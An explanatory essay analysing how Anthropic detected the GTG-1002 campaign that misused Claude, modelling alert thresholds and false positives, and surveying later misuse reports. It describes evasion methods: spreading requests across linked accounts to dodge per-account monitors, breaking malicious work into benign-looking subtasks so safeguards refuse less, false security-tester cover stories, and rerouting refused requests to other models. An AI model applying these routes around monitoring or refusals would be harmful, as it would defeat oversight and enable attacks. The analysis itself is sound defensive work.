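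The value of a flag depends on what follows it. If it stops the work, nearly all of the harm falls on defenders. If it sends the request to a person, reviewing a million requests at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for some 40 full-time reviewers. The system could also silently record the request as one weak sign among many. This reduces honest users' privacy somewhat but doesn't delay them, and it makes the flag useful because a weak sign can mean a good deal when it keeps recurring.

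### Adding up weak signs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier judges each request alone and raises an alert on one in 1,000 of an attacker's requests and one in 10,000 of an honest tester's. As in the earlier examples, 1,000 accounts in a million belong to attackers, and every account sends 5,000 requests. An attacker's account produces five alerts on average, and an honest account produces half an alert.

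Anthropic could investigate after a single alert or wait for several. The table uses the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for how often rare, independent events occur.

| Alerts before an investigation | Attackers investigated, out of 1,000 | Honest testers investigated, out of 999,000 | Attackers' share of investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 993 | about 393,000 | 0.3% |
| Three | 875 | about 14,400 | 6% |
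| Five | 560 | about 170 | 77% |

The classifier is equally weak in every row. Waiting for five alerts lets 44 per cent of the attackers through, but it reduces the cases to a number that a small team could examine.

An attacker can undo this by spreading the work across accounts. If ten accounts send 500 requests each, every account produces half an alert on average, the same as an honest tester's. The chance that at least one of them reaches five alerts is about 0.2 per cent. If Anthropic can link the ten accounts, their combined average is five again. Dividing evidence among instances had the same effect in the earlier example. For this reason, GTG-1002's many accounts and hidden network may have delayed detection more than its false story did.

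Alerts can accumulate quickly. At two requests per second, 5,000 requests take about 42 minutes. This suggests that much of the two weeks was due to the difficulty of recognising and connecting the signs, and less to a shortage of them. It doesn't show that Anthropic could have found the group within an hour, because GTG-1002 reached that sort of speed only at its peak and Anthropic has not published the campaign's total number of requests.

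The example makes the method look better than it is in two ways. First, it assumes that honest accounts send no more requests than attackers do. A large security firm that sent 50,000 requests would also average five alerts, so a fair monitor would have to account for volume. Second, it treats false alarms as independent, but a classifier that misjudges a tester's favourite tool will probably misjudge it every time. The same honest people would then be wrongly flagged again and again, probably those doing the most intrusive work.

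In a review of 30 days of use that it linked to institutions of states it regards as adversaries, Anthropic identified about 35 separate research projects, and the majority were routine civilian work. That search concerned biology and started from who the users were instead of from alerts, but it shows that even a narrow search can return mainly harmless work.

### The new safeguards

Anthropic began adding detection for similar behaviour during the ten-day investigation. In its full report, it wrote that it had improved its cyber classifiers, was building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks early, and was developing ways to investigate large operations spread across many accounts. It also used the attack pattern to inform its policies on cyber harm. These measures, particularly the work on distributed operations, address the weaknesses that Graham described. Anthropic has not published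 test results, such as how long a campaign like GTG-1002's would now go unnoticed or how many more honest testers the new classifiers interrupt.

A later Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differed from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how they organised and directed the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill. Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and extended its probes to cover more of their behaviour. A probe is usually a small detector that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text.

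The finding fits GTG-1002 and supports monitoring whole operations, because one request rarely shows how someone has organised a thousand. Such monitoring also risks flagging Anthropic's most capable honest customers, since serious security firms use AI in organised ways too.

Verification is one way to separate the two groups. Anthropic already loosens its cyber restrictions for professionals it has checked through the Cyber Verification Program. In the biology discussion of its September 2026 report, Anthropic argued that a classifier cannot both allow beneficial work and prevent harm when the two look alike and nobody can reliably identify the user's intent. It concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities was through programmes for trusted users, backed by information about their accounts and institutions and by enough stored data to notice misuse. The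 argument also applies to penetration testing, though less well to small organisations that have no credentials to show.

Graham also asked Congress for better channels between AI developers and the government. The record of the House Committee on Homeland Security suggests that existing channels were limited. When Representative Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber agency could see when criminals misuse AI tools, Graham said he was not familiar with the details. After the hearing, Representative James Walkinshaw sent him a written question about keeping AI safe in the age of quantum computing. Graham replied with recommendations on model testing, chip exports and formal channels for sharing intelligence in real time, but he added nothing about how Anthropic had found the campaign.

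There is some evidence that sharing information helps. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its platform led Anthropic to an operation that used Claude to mass-produce political posts in Kenya, and outside researchers pointed Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Each company sees only the use of its own models, so a group that moves between companies can look new each time.

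### Whether the two methods returned

Anthropic published its next broad account of misuse on 10 September 2026, covering operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. In the case closest to GTG-1002's method, an Iranian group used free accounts spread over 16 single-operator organisations to build malware and fake login pages, dividing its projects into web-development requests that each looked benign. Anthropic reported that Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, which is within the range of its published refusal tests. The safeguards "performed less consistently" when the group broke the work into smaller, later sessions.

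Anthropic gave no figure for the second result, which matters most here. If splitting a job into subtasks cut the refusal rate from 90 per cent to 80, it would be a minor problem, but if it cut the rate to 10, refusals would do little to stop anyone patient enough to split the job.

The same pattern appeared in weapons work, where a group in northern Yemen had separate Claude instances research, write and review guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions so that no single one revealed the whole aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods needed even less concealment, because price enquiries and tender documents look mundane. Anthropic called such activity particularly challenging to identify.

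Anthropic doesn't describe anyone in the report's cyber cases falsely claiming to be a security tester, as GTG-1002 did. But it says little there about what the attackers told Claude, so the omission isn't good evidence that they stopped making the claim. Two of the groups used publicly available penetration-testing software, so some attackers may not have needed a story of their own. Elsewhere in the report, people still pretended to have respectable purposes. A person in China who was drafting a specification for an anti-torpedo weapon posed as an American defence manufacturer, and the Russian buyer claimed that a set of sensors was for civilian biomedical work.

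Anthropic does not report how long it took to detect each cyber operation, so outsiders cannot tell whether detection now takes less than two weeks. The attacks leave little time for detection. One criminal group went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours, and another attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

Closing accounts may not keep a determined user out for long either. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virus researchers access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The operator was back within days, and later changed the platform so that other companies' more permissive models handled the requests Claude would refuse. GTG-1002 could do the same, because it built its framework on an open standard and kept the software after Anthropic's bans.
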